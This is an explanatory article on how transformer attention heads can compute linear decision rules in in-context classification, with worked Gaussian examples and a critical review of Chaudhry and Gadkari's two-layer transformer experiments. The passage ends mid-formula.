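# How transformer attention heads implement linear decision rules

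## What a linear decision rule is and how attention could compute one

A linear decision rule sorts items into two classes by multiplying each of an item's features by a weight, adding up the products and comparing the total with a threshold. The transformer, the neural network behind today's language models, has no component designed to do this. But a transformer trained on many small classification problems can use a few labelled items (the examples) from a new problem in its input to classify an unlabelled item (the query) roughly as a linear rule would. Solving a new task this way, from examples in the input and without changing the model's own weights, is called in-context learning.

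Much of the research on how transformers implement linear decision rules concerns attention heads, which take a weighted average of information at other positions in the input and add it to the current position. Whether these averages can be used to compute a linear rule depends on the calculations the rule involves.

### Two clouds of points

Suppose that each item has two features, so that it is a point x = (x₁, x₂) on a plane, and that the two classes form two clouds of points. A linear rule chooses class 1 when

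w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > b

and class 0 otherwise. The points where w·x equals b lie on a straight line at right angles to w, with one class on each side.

Four examples are enough to determine such a rule. If class 1 contains (4, 3) and (6, 3), and class 0 contains (1, 2) and (3, 0), the class means are (5, 3) and (2, 1). Their difference, (3, 2), is w. Placing the boundary through the midpoint between the means, (3.5, 2), gives the threshold b = 3 × 3.5 + 2 × 2 = 14.5. A query at (3, 4) scores 3 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 17, which is 2.5 above the threshold, so the rule assigns it to class 1.

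If every point, including the query, moves ten units right and ten up, the difference between the means is still (3, 2), but the query's total rises to 67 and the correct threshold to 64.5. The margin is still 2.5. A rule that kept the old threshold would put all five points in class 1. The threshold therefore has to shift with the examples. One way to achieve this is centring, which means subtracting the average of the examples.

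The weights can also be written as a sum over examples. Give class 1 the label y = +1 and class 0 the label y = −1. With N examples, half in each class,

w = (2/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ.

In the case above the sum is (10, 6) − (4, 2) = (6, 4), and half of that is (3, 2) again. This form matters because an attention head also produces a sum with one term for each example.

### Why this rule and not another

For some data, the difference of means gives the best possible decision rule. Let p₁(x) be the probability density of a point x under class 1 and p₀(x) its density under class 0. The log-likelihood ratio (LLR), log p₁(x) − log p₀(x), is positive when the density is higher under class 1 and negative when it is higher under class 0.

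Take two round Gaussian clouds (bell-shaped in every direction) with variance 1 and means m₁ and m₀. The log-density of a point under either class is a constant minus half the squared distance to that class's mean, so

LLR(x) = ½‖x − m₀‖² − ½‖x − m₁‖² = (m₁ − m₀)·x − (m₁ − m₀)·(m₁ + m₀)/2.

The squared length of x appears in both terms and cancels, leaving a weighted sum of features minus a threshold. If one cloud were wider than the other, a squared term would remain and the boundary would be curved. For the query at (3, 4), the squared distances to the two means are 5 and 10. Half their difference is 2.5, the same margin as before, so the query is about twelve times as probable under class 1 as under class 0.

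In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) write the two means as k + μ and k − μ, where k is a shift common to both classes. Their version of the LLR is 2μ·x − 2μ·k. In the four-example case, μ is (1.5, 1) and k is the midpoint of the two means, (3.5, 2).

A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything in the data that bears on the question. For a choice between two fully specified classes, the LLR is a minimal sufficient statistic, which reduces any number of features to a single number without losing information relevant to the choice. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933) that, among all tests with the same rate of false alarms, none detects the alternative more often than a test that puts a threshold on the likelihood ratio. The ratio ranks every possible observation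 by how many correct detections it adds per false alarm, so a test that accepts observations in that order makes the most correct detections for a given rate of false alarms.

The theorem assumes that both distributions are known. Four examples give only estimates of the means, and substituting those estimates into the optimal formula gives a plug-in rule.

The LLR also determines what a trained network should output. The log-odds that the query belongs to class 1 equal the LLR plus the log of the ratio of the class frequencies, and the second term is zero when the classes are equally common. Training with log loss pushes the network's output towards these log-odds. Researchers who use Gaussian classes can therefore calculate the correct output and look inside the network for the parts of that calculation.

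### An attention head, step by step

A transformer keeps one vector for each position in its input. In the tasks covered here, an example's vector carries its features and its label, while the query's vector carries only features. Each layer adds its results to these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at a position the residual stream. Two kinds of component add to it: attention heads, which move information between positions, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network that follows attention in each layer and acts on each position separately.

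At the query's position, one head does the following.

1. It multiplies the current vector by a matrix W_Q to get a "query vector", and the vector at every position i by a matrix W_K to get a "key". (The word "query" has two meanings here, the unlabelled item and this vector. At the position of the unlabelled item they coincide in place but not in content.)
2. It takes the dot product of the query vector with each key and divides it by the square root of the key's length in dimensions. The result is the score sᵢ.
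3. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). The weights are all positive and add up to 1.
4. It multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix W_V to get a "value" vᵢ, and forms the weighted average Σ aᵢvᵢ.
5. It multiplies that average by an output matrix W_O and adds the result to the residual stream.

W_Q and W_K appear only in the attention scores and form the QK circuit, while W_V and W_O appear only in what the head carries from one position to another and form the OV circuit. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes the QK circuit as setting how much one position attends to another, and the OV circuit as setting what a position contributes once it receives attention. In a thought experiment from Elhage and colleagues, we run a one-layer model without MLPs once, record all its attention weights,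 then run it again with those weights frozen. The output of the second run is a linear function of the input, because all the nonlinearity was in the softmax, which is part of the QK circuit.

A layer has several heads. Textbooks usually describe stacking the heads' results into one long vector and multiplying it by a single matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so none uses another's output.

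Addition is what makes it possible to speak of votes. Suppose that the model's answer is the component of the final residual stream along some direction u, with positive values for class 1. If three heads write h₁, h₂ and h₃, the answer contains

u·(h₁ + h₂ + h₃) = u·h₁ + u·h₂ + u·h₃.

If three heads contribute +0.6, +0.3 and −0.2, the total is +0.7 for class 1. Each contribution is a signed vote, and no step beyond this addition is needed to combine them. Chaudhry and Gadkari propose a hypothesis of this kind, the voting account, for the first-layer heads of a two-layer transformer.

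Two features of real transformers make a simple sum of the heads' contributions a less accurate description of the output. First, layer normalisation rescales the residual stream, so the effect of one head's contribution depends on the size of everything else at that position. Second, the sum is exact only for the direct route from a head to the output, and a contribution from an early layer also passes through later heads and MLPs, which may amplify it, cancel it or use it for something else.

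### What a head computes when its scores are small

Softmax is an exponential divided by a sum of exponentials, and nothing about that looks linear. For small scores, however, it almost is. When s is close to zero, exp(s) is about 1 + s. The sum over N examples is then about N(1 + s̄), where s̄ is the mean score, and the weight of example i becomes

aᵢ ≈ (1 + sᵢ) / (N(1 + s̄)) ≈ (1/N)(1 + sᵢ − s̄).

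Every example gets a weight of 1/N plus a correction, which is positive if its score is above average and negative if it is below. The corrections add up to zero. Lu, Han and colleagues (2026) carry the expansion one step further in *ZeroS*. The next term depends on the squared deviations of the scores from their mean, so the approximation is good as long as the scores are close together. Their common level does not matter, since adding the same constant to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged.

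Putting these weights into the head's average gives

Σ aᵢvᵢ ≈ v̄ + (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)vᵢ,

the plain average of the values plus the covariance between scores and values, that is, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. Now let the QK circuit compare features by a dot product with a small multiplier γ, so that sᵢ = γ xᵢ·x_q for a query x_q. The second term becomes

γ [(1/N) Σ vᵢ(xᵢ − x̄)]·x_q.

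The bracketed term depends only on the examples. The query appears once, in a dot product, so this part of the output is a weighted sum of the query's features, with weights the head computes from the examples.

To illustrate this numerically with the four examples, let γ = 0.01, let each example's value be its label (+1 or −1), and let the query be (3, 4).

| Example | Label | Score | Weight by the approximation | Exact softmax weight |
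|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | +1 | 0.24 | 0.264 | 0.263 |
| (6, 3) | +1 | 0.30 | 0.279 | 0.279 |
| (1, 2) | −1 | 0.11 | 0.231 | 0.231 |
| (3, 0) | −1 | 0.09 | 0.226 | 0.226 |

The weighted average of the labels is 0.085, which is exactly γ/2 times 17, the query's total w·x under the linear rule. One softmax head has therefore computed the weighted sum, scaled by γ/2, without being given w.

The head has not computed the threshold. A query at (2, 1), the mean of class 0, has a total of 8, which is below the threshold of 14.5 and should put it in class 0. The head instead returns about +0.04, on the side of class 1, because the approximation subtracts the average from the examples' features but not from the query's. Some other part of the network has to supply the threshold or shift the query before the head compares it with the examples.

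An attention head can easily compute one ingredient of the threshold, the midpoint between the classes. If the head's query and key matrices are zero, it gives every position the same weight and returns the plain average of its values. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (2026) uses such a head in a construction. When the values are the features, the average here is the midpoint, (3.5, 2). A class mean or midpoint is a partial statistic, meaning a summary of the examples that supplies part of what the decision needs.

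When the scores are large, the same head instead copies the label of whichever example has the largest dot product with the query. At γ = 1 the scores for the query at (3, 4) are 24, 30, 11 and 9, and the example at (6, 3) takes more than 99 per cent of the weight. At every γ the head is a kernel smoother, which predicts by averaging the examples' labels, each weighted by its similarity to the query. The smoother becomes a linear function of the query only when γ is small.

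Softmax attention can also behave linearly without small scores if there are many examples. If infinitely many points are drawn from a single Gaussian and each point x is weighted in proportion to exp(a·x), their weighted mean differs from the Gaussian's mean by the covariance matrix times a, however large a is. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) uses this fact to show that, in its setting, a softmax head makes the same predictions in the limit, up to a constant, as a head of linear attention, a simplified variant that uses the raw scores as weights. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for long inputs with centred Gaussian data.

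That result assumes a single Gaussian, so it does not apply directly to two labelled clouds, which form a mixture. A short calculation shows that if both clouds are round with variance 1, and the head uses labels as values and sees infinitely many examples, split equally between the clouds, it returns tanh(γ w·x_q / 2), where w is the true difference of means. This S-shaped function compresses large values of the linear total w·x_q but preserves their order.

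Real inputs are finite, so the number of examples relative to the number of features matters. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) derives the link between softmax and linear attention for a single head when examples far outnumber features, but states that the link fails when the two numbers grow in proportion. When examples are few relative to features, a proof about linear attention is therefore only a guide to how a softmax model behaves.

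### Evidence for and against an answer

Softmax weights are never negative, so, as Lu and colleagues stress, one head can only blend the values it reads and cannot subtract one position's value from another's. In the table above, the average could still fall on either side of zero because the labels could be positive or negative. In general, a model can subtract through the signs of its values, its output matrices, or a second head that writes in the opposite direction.

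This lets us classify heads as forwarding or suppressing. A head forwards evidence when it adds it to the output with its sign kept, which raises the answer that the evidence supports. A head suppresses when it writes against an answer or adds evidence with its sign reversed. If an output matrix multiplies the 0.085 above by 10 along the class-1 direction, the head forwards its evidence with a contribution of +0.85. If the multiplier is −10, the contribution is −0.85 and the head suppresses class 1. Chaudhry and Gadkari use the two terms together once without defining them, so the definitions here are based on the sign of the contribution.

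A component can suppress class 1 on every query and still help make the rule correct. The correct margin for the query was 17 − 14.5, and a component that supplied the −14.5 would have this effect.

Whether a head forwards or suppresses depends on the QK and OV circuits together. For example, a head with γ = −0.01 gives slightly more weight to dissimilar examples. If its OV circuit also reverses the labels, the two reversals cancel to first order, and the head again contributes about +0.085.

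In language models, the OV circuit alone can be informative. Elhage and colleagues examined the eigenvalues of the full path from an attended token to the output. Positive eigenvalues roughly mean that attending to certain tokens makes those same tokens more likely as the next word. By that measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying. They did not treat this as proof of copying, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the probability of some attended tokens. They also found heads with large negative eigenvalues that attend mainly to their own position. They suggested that these heads may clear old information out of the residual stream, in which case the negative sign does not mean that the heads oppose an answer.

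### How researchers find out what a head does

The logit lens applies the model's final output map to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to see what answer can be read from it. This method is correlational, so a readable answer at layer 1 does not prove that later layers use it. The residual stream may also contain an answer in a form that the output map does not pick up.

OV alignment is the cosine of the angle between the direction a head's OV circuit writes and the direction the output reads. It too is correlational. It leaves out the attention weights, so a head that writes the same constant for every query can score as high as one that carries evidence. Its absolute value also does not distinguish forwarding from suppression.

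Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with an uninformative value, and measures how the answer changes. Activation patching replaces the output with the same component's output on another input. Both methods are causal because the researcher changes the component and observes the effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that patching from a corrupted input into a clean run shows what breaks the behaviour, while the reverse shows what restores it.

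*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews why the field moved towards intervening on attention heads. Earlier experiments had found that very different attention patterns could yield the same prediction, and that removing the positions with the most attention often changed little. Interventions can also miss a head's contribution. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may have almost no effect while removing both ruins the result, and later components may compensate for a missing head. This is a serious concern when several heads contribute to one decision, since their evidence may overlap.

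The effect of an ablation also depends on what replaces the component's output. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, which, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes, typically puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output, and resample ablation substitutes its output on a randomly chosen input. Suppose a head in a linear rule contributes evidence that varies around zero, plus a constant −2 that is part of the threshold. Zero ablation removes both and shifts the boundary, while mean ablation removes only the evidence and leaves the boundary in place. A drop in accuracy after zero ablation could therefore come from the lost constant alone. As a further control, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares the effect of an intervention with that of an arbitrary disturbance of the same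 size at the same place.

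## A two-layer transformer that separates shifted Gaussian clouds

In a March 2026 ICLR workshop paper, Chaudhry and Gadkari trained small transformers on classification problems whose optimal rule is known, then looked inside the networks for signs of that rule. The optimal rule is linear in Task A and quadratic in Task B, where a linear rule does little better than guessing. Task B serves as a contrast because anything that appears in both tasks cannot be specific to linear rules.

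### The network and its input

The network has two layers, each with four attention heads and an MLP with 512 hidden units. Its vectors have 128 dimensions, and it has roughly 400,000 weights. It is a bidirectional encoder, so every position can attend to every other position, rather than only to itself and earlier ones as in a GPT-type language model. The examples can therefore exchange information in the first layer before the query reads from them in the second.

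Each problem consists of 32 examples and one query, all with 16 features. One learned linear map turns an example's features into a 128-dimensional vector, and a second does the same for its label (0 or 1). The network adds these two vectors and a learned vector that marks the position in the input.

The weights of the linear rule are a sum of products yᵢxᵢ, each a label times a feature vector. In this input format, each example's position contains only the sum of a label vector and a feature vector, so the network has to compute the products itself. An attention head can do this if its scores depend on the features and its values depend on the labels, as in the four-example calculation above. An MLP can also approximate the products, since it is nonlinear and each position encodes both the label and the features.

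Chaudhry and Gadkari's network applies layer normalisation after each attention step and each MLP, as in the original transformer. Most recent models normalise before these steps instead. The sum of the first-layer heads' outputs, including any votes they cast, is therefore rescaled as soon as it joins the residual stream, and three more times before the end of the second layer.

Training ran for 20 epochs with log loss on the query's label. Each step used 64 newly generated problems, so the network could not succeed by memorising them. As a result, accuracy in Task A was almost the same on training problems (77.5 per cent) and validation problems (78.3 per cent). All accuracies below are averages over three training runs with different random seeds, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

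### Task A: two clouds with a common shift

For each problem in Task A, the program draws a unit vector μ uniformly at random and a shift k whose 16 coordinates each have a standard deviation of 3. Points in class 1 come from a Gaussian with mean k + μ, and points in class 0 come from one with mean k − μ. Both Gaussians have variance 1 in every direction.

The LLR is again half the difference between the query's squared distances to the two class means. Let z = x − k be the query's position relative to the midpoint between the classes. The two squares then differ only in the sign of their cross term, which leaves

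LLR(x) = ½‖z + μ‖² − ½‖z − μ‖² = 2μ·z = 2μ·(x − k).

This is a linear rule with weights 2μ and threshold 2μ·k. It is equivalent to centring the query and checking which side of the midpoint it is on.

The same formula gives the best possible accuracy. For a query from class 1, z is μ plus noise of variance 1, so the LLR has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. For class 0, the mean is −2. The sign of the LLR is correct with probability Φ(1), or about 84.1 per cent, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Chaudhry and Gadkari's oracle, a classifier that applies the formula with the true μ and k, scored 84.6 ± 1.0 per cent. No classifier can avoid the remaining errors, because the clouds overlap.

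The shift has a typical length of 3 × √16 = 12, while the class means are only 2 apart. The threshold 2μ·k varies across problems with a standard deviation of 6, while the average scores of the two classes differ by only 4. A network that learned one fixed threshold would therefore often put both clouds on the same side of it.

### Task B: two clouds with the same centre

In Task B both classes are centred on the origin and differ only in their spread. For each problem, the program draws a standard deviation for each class, σ₀ and σ₁, independently and uniformly between 0.5 and 3. In d dimensions, the log-density of a round Gaussian centred on the origin is

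log p(x | σ) = −(d/2) log(2πσ²) − ‖x‖²/(2σ²).

Subtracting the expression for class 0 from the one for class 1 gives

LLR(x) = (d/2) log(σ₀²/σ₁²) + (‖x‖²/2)(1/σ₀² − 1/σ₁²).

There is no linear term, because the first term does not depend on the query and the second depends on the query only through its squared length, which Chaudhry and Gadkari call its energy.

Suppose σ₀ is 1 and σ₁ is 2. With 16 features, the LLR is −11.1 + 0.375‖x‖², which is positive when ‖x‖² exceeds 29.6. The boundary is therefore a sphere with a radius of about 5.4. The average squared length is 16 in class 0 and 64 in class 1, so this test classifies about 97 per cent of points correctly. A flat boundary through the origin has half of each class on each side, so its accuracy is exactly 50 per cent. Moving it outwards helps a little, because more of the wide cloud than of the narrow one extends beyond it, but the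 best flat boundary reaches only about 58 per cent.

The direction of the test also changes between problems, because a long query vector is evidence for whichever class has the wider spread. The network has to learn from the examples which class that is. If the two spreads are nearly equal, even the exact formula does little better than chance, and such problems lower the oracle's average to 84.0 per cent.

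### How close the networks come to the optimal rule

| Task | Network's accuracy (%) | Oracle's accuracy (%) | Agreement of output with the LLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, shift scale 3 | 78.3 ± 0.3 | 84.6 ± 1.0 | r = 0.86 |
| B | 83.0 ± 0.5 | 84.0 ± 1.0 | rank correlation 0.98 |
| A, shift scale 9 | 64.7 ± 4.8 | not reported | r = 0.57 |

In Task B the network almost matches the oracle. Its rank correlation of 0.98 with the true LLR means that it puts queries in nearly the same order, although its scores may be stretched or compressed. Chaudhry and Gadkari therefore claim only that their models approximate the optimal statistic "up to some monotonic transformation". Such a transformation preserves the order of the scores, so a classifier needs only the right cut-off to make the same decisions.

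In Task A the network is about six points short of the oracle. The correlation of 0.86 between its output and the LLR means a straight-line fit accounts for about three quarters of the variance. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because the oracle is given μ and k while the network has to estimate them from 32 noisy examples. Estimation is easier in Task B, which has only two unknown numbers, σ₀ and σ₁, whereas μ and k in Task A have 16 coordinates each. Every feature of every example in Task B also provides information about either σ₀ or σ₁.

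Chaudhry and Gadkari's test with larger shifts is more damaging. They trained networks on shifts of scale 3 and tested them on shifts of scale 9. The optimal rule's accuracy stays at 84.1 per cent, because it subtracts the shift k whatever its size, but the networks' accuracy fell to 64.7 per cent. The networks had therefore learned to compensate only for shifts of roughly the size used in training, rather than to subtract the shift in general.

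During training, accuracy on the large shifts also rose later than accuracy on the ordinary ones. Chaudhry and Gadkari compare this to "grokking", in which some small networks first fit the training data and only later jump to solving the task in general. Here the jump was only partial. They conclude that the network performs amortised approximate inference, meaning that training has fitted one function that approximately solves a family of problems, and that this function fails outside the family. If the first-layer heads do vote, the sum of their votes approximates the LLR only within the training range.

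### What happens when the network or the data changes

Chaudhry and Gadkari also ran what they call ablations on Task A, training each variant of the network from scratch under a changed condition. These show what the network needs in order to learn the task, whereas ablating a component of a finished model tests that component's causal role.

| Change | Accuracy in Task A (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 78.3 ± 0.3 |
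| No position vectors | 78.2 ± 0.5 |
| Random position vectors, not trained | 78.1 ± 0.6 |
| Examples in shuffled order, labels attached | 78.0 ± 0.6 |
| More examples | 75.9 ± 4.3 |
| 10% of example labels flipped | 70.2 ± 11.6 |
| 20% of example labels flipped | 53.3 ± 5.7 |
| 40% of example labels flipped | 49.7 ± 1.4 |
| Query and key matrices frozen | 49.6 ± 1.3 |
| All attention matrices frozen | 50.4 ± 0.7 |
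| Features and labels at separate positions | 49.4 ± 1.2 |
| Labels shuffled among examples | 49.6 ± 1.3 |
| Labels removed | 50.2 ± 1.6 |

Removing the position vectors, replacing them with fixed random ones or shuffling the examples makes no measurable difference. A network that computes class means or similar averages would be expected to behave this way, because an average does not depend on the order of its terms. But the result does not favor the voting account over a kernel smoother, whose output does not depend on order either.

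Accuracy falls to chance when the labels are removed or assigned to the wrong examples. The task's design guarantees this result when there are no labels. The directions μ and −μ are equally probable, so even a perfect separation of the two clouds would not show which one is class 1. Removing the labels is still a useful check that the correct answer does not leak into the input in some other way.

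In one variant, the query and key matrices keep their random initial values while the value and output matrices learn, so training can change what the heads write but not which positions they attend to. In another, all four matrices are frozen and only the MLPs and embeddings learn. Both variants remain at chance, so the network needs learned attention scores to learn this task under this training schedule. This is evidence against the idea that the heads only need to mix the examples at random and the MLPs can do the rest.

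**Input format.** Chaudhry and Gadkari included an interleaved variant to test whether a network this small needs the features and label in a single vector to learn efficiently. This variant places each example's features and label at separate positions, one after the other, in the style of a language model. The network must first use one of its two attention steps to match each label with the right features. Performance on this variant stayed at chance.

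The frozen and interleaved variants are at chance even on their training problems, with accuracies between 49.7 and 49.9 per cent. Because they never learned the task, we cannot tell how well a solution of theirs would generalise. They may still be able to represent the rule, since longer training or a different learning rate might have produced a solution.

**Label noise.** If a fraction p of the labels is flipped, the expected average of the products yᵢ(xᵢ − k) shrinks to 1 − 2p times its original size but still points along μ. With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, 60 per cent of the signal remains, and a rule that knew k and averaged the 32 products would still classify more than 70 per cent of queries correctly. The network classified only 53.3 per cent correctly, so training on noisy examples did not produce a network that could combine the information still available in them. At 10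 per cent noise the confidence interval spans more than 20 points, so the three runs must have differed widely, perhaps because some learned the task and others did not.

With more examples in the context, accuracy was slightly lower, at 75.9 per cent, although the interval includes the original result. More examples should help any method that estimates class means, because the estimates become more precise, but this result does not show that the network used the extra examples.

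### Where the decision becomes readable

Chaudhry and Gadkari used three measurements to investigate how the networks reach their answers.

The first is the logit lens, whose output they correlated with the true LLR at each stage. In Task A, information about the decision appears early in the residual stream. In Task B, the correlation is close to zero at the stages labeled "layer 0" and "layer 1" and rises sharply only at the final output. A two-layer network has only one layer output before its final one, so these labels make most sense if "layer 0" is the input embedding and "layer 1" is the first layer's output. On that reading, the first layer's output in Task B contains nothing that the output map can use.

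The first layer may still have done much of the computation. As *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) points out, the logit lens shows only how close the residual stream is to a state from which the answer can be read directly. That paper considers only models that normalise before each block, where the residual stream at any depth is the exact sum of everything added so far. In Chaudhry and Gadkari's network, each normalisation rescales the sum, which makes logit-lens readings at different depths harder to compare.

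The second measurement, OV alignment, is above 0.7 in the first layer for Task A and below 0.26 for Task B. For comparison, two random directions in 128 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.09. The first-layer heads therefore write largely along the direction that determines the answer in Task A, but mostly at right angles to it in Task B.

The third measurement compares the network with a rival explanation, kernel smoothing. Chaudhry and Gadkari used a smoother known as the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, with the weights

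aᵢ = exp(x_q·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(x_q·xⱼ),

which are those of a softmax head that compares the raw features without any learned matrices. The correlation between this estimator and the network's output in Task A is only about 0.33. They regard this as falsifying the hypothesis that the network merely smooths labels by raw similarity.

That conclusion holds for this smoother, which is poorly suited to the task. Every point in a problem contains the same shift k, so the dot product of two points consists mainly of terms involving k. Whether the points belong to the same class changes the expected product by only 2, from −1 to +1, while the product of k with an example's random noise has a standard deviation of about 12. With weights this sensitive, the smoother usually copies the label of whichever example lies furthest out in the direction of the shift, and that label has little to do with the query's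 class. Chaudhry and Gadkari point out that a plain dot-product kernel cannot allow for the shift unless the data are centred first. A smoother that used centred points or much smaller scores would be a stronger alternative, and the low correlation does not rule it out.

### Voting in one task, a sequence of steps in the other

Based on these measurements, Chaudhry and Gadkari suggest that the first-layer heads in Task A work in parallel as a voting ensemble. In this account, each head computes part of the evidence and writes it along the direction that the output reads, and the residual stream adds the parts up into a decision. The early logit-lens signal and the high OV alignment would be expected under this hypothesis. Chaudhry and Gadkari state it cautiously, describing "patterns consistent with a voting-style ensemble" in their abstract.

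For Task B, they propose that the early layers compute the statistics that the decision requires, such as the squared length of the query. On this account, these intermediate results are orthogonal to the output direction, so they do not show up in the logit lens until the final step has combined them.

Two layers could carry out this sequence as follows, although Chaudhry and Gadkari do not trace it through the network. In the first layer, the MLP approximates the squared length of each example and of the query at their respective positions. In the second layer, the heads average the examples' squared lengths separately for each class, which gives estimates of the two variances. The second MLP then compares the query's squared length with the threshold that these variances imply. Neither the variance estimates nor the query's squared length determines the class alone, because a long query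 may belong to either class, depending on which is wider.

The linear task has no such obstacle in principle. A head with small scores returns a weighted sum of the query's features, which can count as evidence for a class as soon as the head writes it. But the network could also solve Task A in steps, with the first-layer MLPs forming the products of labels and features and the second-layer heads averaging them. The form of the LLR is compatible with both accounts, so choosing between them requires examining what the trained network does.

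Chaudhry and Gadkari also do not report which heads raise the score of the correct class, which lower it, or whether a head does the same on every query. They mention "forwarding and suppression" only in a parenthesis and do not measure the two separately. Nor do they identify the partial statistic that any one head computes. Four heads could each estimate a different part of μ, or all four could write nearly the same estimate, and alignment would be high in both cases.

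Chaudhry and Gadkari acknowledge that their networks are toys and that their evidence is correlational. They leave causal interventions to future work.

### A causal test on a related problem

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) carried out interventions of this kind on a different task in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*. Their transformers are even smaller, with two layers, one attention head per layer and 4,051 weights. The input is a stream of three-symbol groups in random order. In each group, one symbol stands for a hidden cause with two possible values, and the other two stand for its effects. Each effect matches the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which of three alphabets the symbols come from.

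Evidence in this task adds up as it does in a linear rule. If an effect matches its cause with probability p, observing it shifts the log-odds of the cause up or down by λ = log(p/(1 − p)). Two agreeing effects shift the log-odds by 2λ, and two disagreeing effects cancel. At p = 0.9, λ is about 2.2, so starting from even odds, one effect gives odds of 9 to 1 and two agreeing effects give 81 to 1.

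To test whether the models had learned this addition as a general procedure, Mohammadpour and Franke withheld part of the training data. For one of the three alphabets, they never trained a model to predict the cause after seeing both effects, so it had to carry the procedure over from the other two. Across 45 trained models, the error on these withheld cases was about ten times the overall error but far below that of a random baseline.

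Mohammadpour and Franke found that the two symbols for a variable's values lie further apart in the embedding when the link between cause and effect is stronger. After the attention step, the residual stream contains a coordinate that shows which value of the cause the evidence favours. The final layer normalisation then helps to turn this coordinate into an approximate probability. When they changed the internal representation directly, the model's predictions for the related variables shifted together as Bayes' rule requires. This is causal evidence that the model uses the representation. It also shows that normalisation can be part of the computation, rather than only a change of scale as it would be in a simple sum of votes.

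The result does not carry over directly to Chaudhry and Gadkari's network. The earlier model stores the strength of each piece of evidence in its weights, whereas their network has to infer it from labelled examples in Task A. A layer with only one head also cannot show how several heads divide the computation. Chaudhry and Gadkari's code is on GitHub, so other researchers can retrain the four-head network and remove its first-layer heads one at a time.

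## Does the voting account fit the task?

Task A has a known optimal rule, so the accuracy that each candidate mechanism would reach can be calculated and compared with the 78.3 per cent that Chaudhry and Gadkari report. The calculated figures below are based on their paper's description of the data and are not taken from the paper itself. The data have 16 features, 32 examples, a unit vector μ, a shift k with a standard deviation of 3 in each coordinate, and noise of variance 1.

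### How much accuracy 32 examples allow

Unlike the oracle, the network has to estimate μ and k. Suppose that 16 examples belong to each class, with averages m̂₁ and m̂₀. Half the difference of the averages estimates μ, and half their sum estimates k:

μ̂ = (m̂₁ − m̂₀)/2 and k̂ = (m̂₁ + m̂₀)/2.

Each class average has an error variance of 1/16 per coordinate, so each of these two estimates has an error variance of (1/16 + 1/16)/4 = 1/32. The plug-in rule chooses class 1 when μ̂·(x − k̂) is positive.

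For a query from class 1, x − k̂ is μ plus noise. The noise has variance 1 + 1/32 per coordinate, made up of the query's own noise and the error in k̂. The score therefore averages 1, and its noise has variance ‖μ̂‖²(1 + 1/32). The expected value of ‖μ̂‖² is 1 + 16/32 = 1.5, because each of the 16 coordinates adds an error variance of 1/32. The accuracy is about

Φ(1/√(1.5 × 1.031)) = Φ(0.80) ≈ 79 per cent.

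Averaging over all possible values of μ̂, or letting the class sizes vary as they do in the real task, changes this by a few tenths of a point at most.

No other method could do noticeably better. Given the examples, the probable directions of μ lie symmetrically around μ̂, so class 1 is more probable exactly when x − k̂ makes an acute angle with μ̂, which is the plug-in rule.

The network is thus within a point of the ceiling for 32 examples, and estimation error accounts for about five of the six points between it and the oracle. The correlations with the true LLR, 0.88 for the plug-in score and 0.86 for the network, lead to the same conclusion. Chaudhry and Gadkari take the scatter in Task A as a sign that the network approximates the rule instead of carrying out exact inference. But exact inference from 32 examples would show almost the same scatter, so their network does better on the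 training distribution than they claim.

Estimation error cannot explain the large-shift result. The errors in μ̂ and k̂ do not depend on the size of k, so the plug-in rule would still score 79 per cent at scale 9, where the network scored only 64.7 per cent.

For N examples, the same formula predicts an accuracy of about Φ(1/√((1 + 16/N)(1 + 1/N))), which is 81 per cent for 64 examples and 83 per cent for 128. Chaudhry and Gadkari's longer-context run gave 75.9 ± 4.3 per cent, and even the top of that interval, 80.2 per cent, is below the prediction for 64 examples. However, the interval is 14 times as wide as the one for the standard run, which suggests that one of the three training runs went badly and could explain the shortfall.

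### The missing threshold

The optimal score is 2μ·x_q − 2μ·k. A first-layer head that compares features and averages labels can supply the first term, as in the four-example calculation, where one head returned the weighted sum but no threshold. The second term is harder to supply because μ·k is the sum μ₁k₁ + μ₂k₂ + … + μ₁₆k₁₆, and each product multiplies two averages over the context, one of a feature signed by its label and one of the same feature without the sign.

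Leaving the term out greatly reduces accuracy. For a query from class 1, μ·x_q is the sum of 1, noise of variance 1, and μ·k, which has variance 9. A rule that uses only the sign of μ·x_q is right with probability Φ(1/√10), or 62 per cent, even with the exact μ. The network scores 78.3 per cent, so some part of it must subtract the shift.

Larger attention scores would not help the first layer do this. Chaudhry and Gadkari's network has no normalisation before the first attention step, so the keys are linear in the features. Moving every example by the same vector therefore changes every score by the same amount, which leaves the softmax weights and any weighted average of labels unchanged. A weighted average of features does move with k, but the output depends only on its component along a direction fixed in training. The threshold needs the component of k along μ, and the direction of μ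 changes from problem to problem.

Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, derive a formula in which this limit is visible. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance and infinitely many examples, one softmax head predicts

f(x) = w·x + b + r σ(s₀ + s·x),

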